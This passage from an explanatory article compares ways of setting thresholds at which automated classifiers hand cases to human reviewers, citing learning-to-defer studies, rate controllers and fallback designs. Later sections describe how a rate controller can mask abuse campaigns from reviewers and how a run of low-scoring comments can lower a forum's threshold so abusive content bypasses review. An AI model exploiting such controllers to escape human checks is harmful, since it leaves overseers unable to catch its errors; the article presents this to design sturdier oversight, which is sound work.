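| Higher value threshold on peak days | 66.7% | 7,846 |
| Elastic budget (8% of the day's estimated value) | 70.1% | 8,188 |
| Fixed daily budget | 16.2% | 3,039 |

The fixed budget was adequate on an ordinary day but ran out during the surge. The elastic budget never ran out because it grew with the value of the day's items. It also never limited anything on the peak days, so its results were identical to those with no budget. The simulation is good evidence against a fixed budget but weak evidence for this elastic one. It was also entirely synthetic, with one random run per setting.

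An elastic budget makes sense for computing, which a company can buy by the minute. With Rath's elastic budget, daily spending was about four times higher on peak days than on ordinary days. A hospital or a forum can't quadruple its reviewers overnight, so when people review the cases, the cap on the queue has to stay close to what the team can handle.

### When the reviewers change too

The right threshold also changes with reviewers' accuracy, and under the earlier cost rule it falls when they make more mistakes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a test of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy mammograms they read correctly fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

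Their system decides whether to escalate using the case itself and a running memory of whether the expert's recent answers were right. They compared it with a standard system that ignores time, using simulated experts:

| Task | Standard system | Memory of recent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs, three annotators (accuracy) | 90.4%, 91.5%, 93.9% | 93.7%, 93.7%, 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays, general group (AUROC) | 0.792 | 0.836 |
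| Hate speech, expert steadily declining (accuracy) | 90.7% | 92.1% |

The photograph test used real annotators' accuracy curves. Replaying those annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, though the smallest could have been due to chance. For the X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the expert's decline to make the methods easier to compare.

Most of the gain came from learning when experts usually tire. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 percentage points on the photographs. A much simpler method, setting a different threshold for each part of the working day, might therefore capture much of the benefit. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped at an unexpected time.

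*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) also allows experts to come and go. The system gets feedback only on whether the action it chose was right, so it sometimes has to choose at random to test the alternatives. Its regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight, grows at most in proportion to $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ cases, so the upper limit on average regret per case falls tenfold when the number of cases rises a thousandfold. If one action is nearly always clearly best, regret grows only with $\sqrt{T}$, and the same tenfold fall requires only a hundredfold increase in cases.

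They tested the method on 100,000 news articles in four categories, with three simulated experts whose specialities and availability changed. The system kept sending articles to experts who labelled them correctly. The test's schedule called for about 6,100 random choices, more than half of which would have given an article a random label. That does little harm with news articles, but a hospital could not label cases at random. A safer design would use random choices only to send some extra cases to people.

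### Speed against oversight

Speed is the best argument for automatic adjustment. A rate controller responds within hundreds of cases, whereas the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. A controller on the alert rate would have reduced the nurses' load sooner, without stopping the alerts entirely. Automatic adjustment also makes staffing easier to plan, because the manager knows roughly what share of cases will go to people.

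A controller that adjusts quickly can also hide a problem before anyone has looked into it, because it holds the escalation rate at its target. If both tiers of the forum's cascade had rate controllers, with targets of 20% and 25%, human reviewers would receive 5% of comments both on a quiet day and during an organised campaign of abuse. Gradual drift is worse, because no single day looks unusual and the threshold may fall for months.

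People can also exploit a rate controller. With a target of 20% and a step of 0.01, 25 comments in a row with very low scores would lower the forum's threshold from 0.90 to 0.70. An abusive comment that the first model wrongly labels acceptable with a score of 0.75 would then appear without review. A smaller step would slow this attack but not prevent it. A controller based on errors is harder to exploit because mistakes raise its threshold. Lee and colleagues tested theirs against an AI agent that chose questions to cause errors. The agent began with only hard questions, which made the system decline more often. It then mixed in easy ones, but accepted error stayed under the 20% target.

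Feedback loops are a further risk. If a system stops consulting an expert it has judged unreliable, it gets no new evidence and can't detect when the expert recovers. Mou and colleagues therefore suggest consulting such an expert occasionally. They also warn that a system that takes over more cases reduces human oversight, which is dangerous if the system is making the mistakes. ParetoBandit has a loop between two of its parts. Forgetting old scores makes the router less certain about expensive models, so it tries them more often, which raises costs and then the penalty. Its designer therefore recommends tuning the rates of forgetting and exploration together.

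A moving threshold also makes decisions harder to explain afterwards. Two claims with the same score may be treated differently because one arrived ten minutes later. With a simple rate controller, the operator can reconstruct any past threshold from the logged scores and the starting value. If the method draws thresholds at random, the operator also needs a record of each draw. A manufacturer of medical software would presumably have to describe the whole procedure in its predetermined change control plan.

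### Limits, alarms and a fallback

Several compromises keep some of the speed of automatic adjustment but leave large changes to people. The easiest is to restrict the threshold to a range the operator has tested on labelled cases, such as 0.85 to 0.93. The controller corrects small shifts within that range. When the threshold reaches either end, the proof no longer applies, so the escalation rate will drift from its target and the operator should receive an alarm.

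The operator can also limit how far the threshold moves in a day. This matters because audits are much slower than the controller. In the example with harder cases, accepted error rose from 4% to 6.9%. An audit of 2% of the 9,000 accepted cases would find about 12 errors instead of 7, which could easily be chance. The rise would take two or three batches of 10,000 cases to stand out, while a controller with a step of 0.01 could finish moving the threshold within a few hundred cases. A daily limit of 0.01 would give the audits time to detect the rise, but the queue would be longer in the meantime.

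A third design starts from a threshold based on costs and moves it only when the queue or the audited error passes a limit:

| Review queue | Audited error | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Within capacity | Within target | Leave the threshold alone |
| Above capacity | Within target | Lower the threshold, within its range |
| Within capacity | Above target | Raise the threshold, within its range |
| Above capacity | Above target | Use the fallback |

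No threshold can help in the last row. In the example, keeping accepted error at 4% takes 2,000 reviews. If reviewers can handle only 1,000, the operator has to give up the error target, let cases wait or turn some away. Waymo suspended its service during the power cut only after a backlog had formed, so it helps to write down beforehand which option to use, what queue length triggers it and who can overrule it.

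The right fallback depends on how much harm a delay would do. A forum can leave 1,000 doubtful comments unpublished until a moderator is free, and an insurer can tell customers that their claims will take longer. A patient who may have sepsis can't wait, so a hospital would need extra staff on call and a way to put the most urgent alerts first. If reviewers can't check every case, they should prioritize those with the highest expected harm, which is the chance of a wrong answer multiplied by the harm it would do. A doubtful claim for a flooded house would come before an equally doubtful one for a windscreen.
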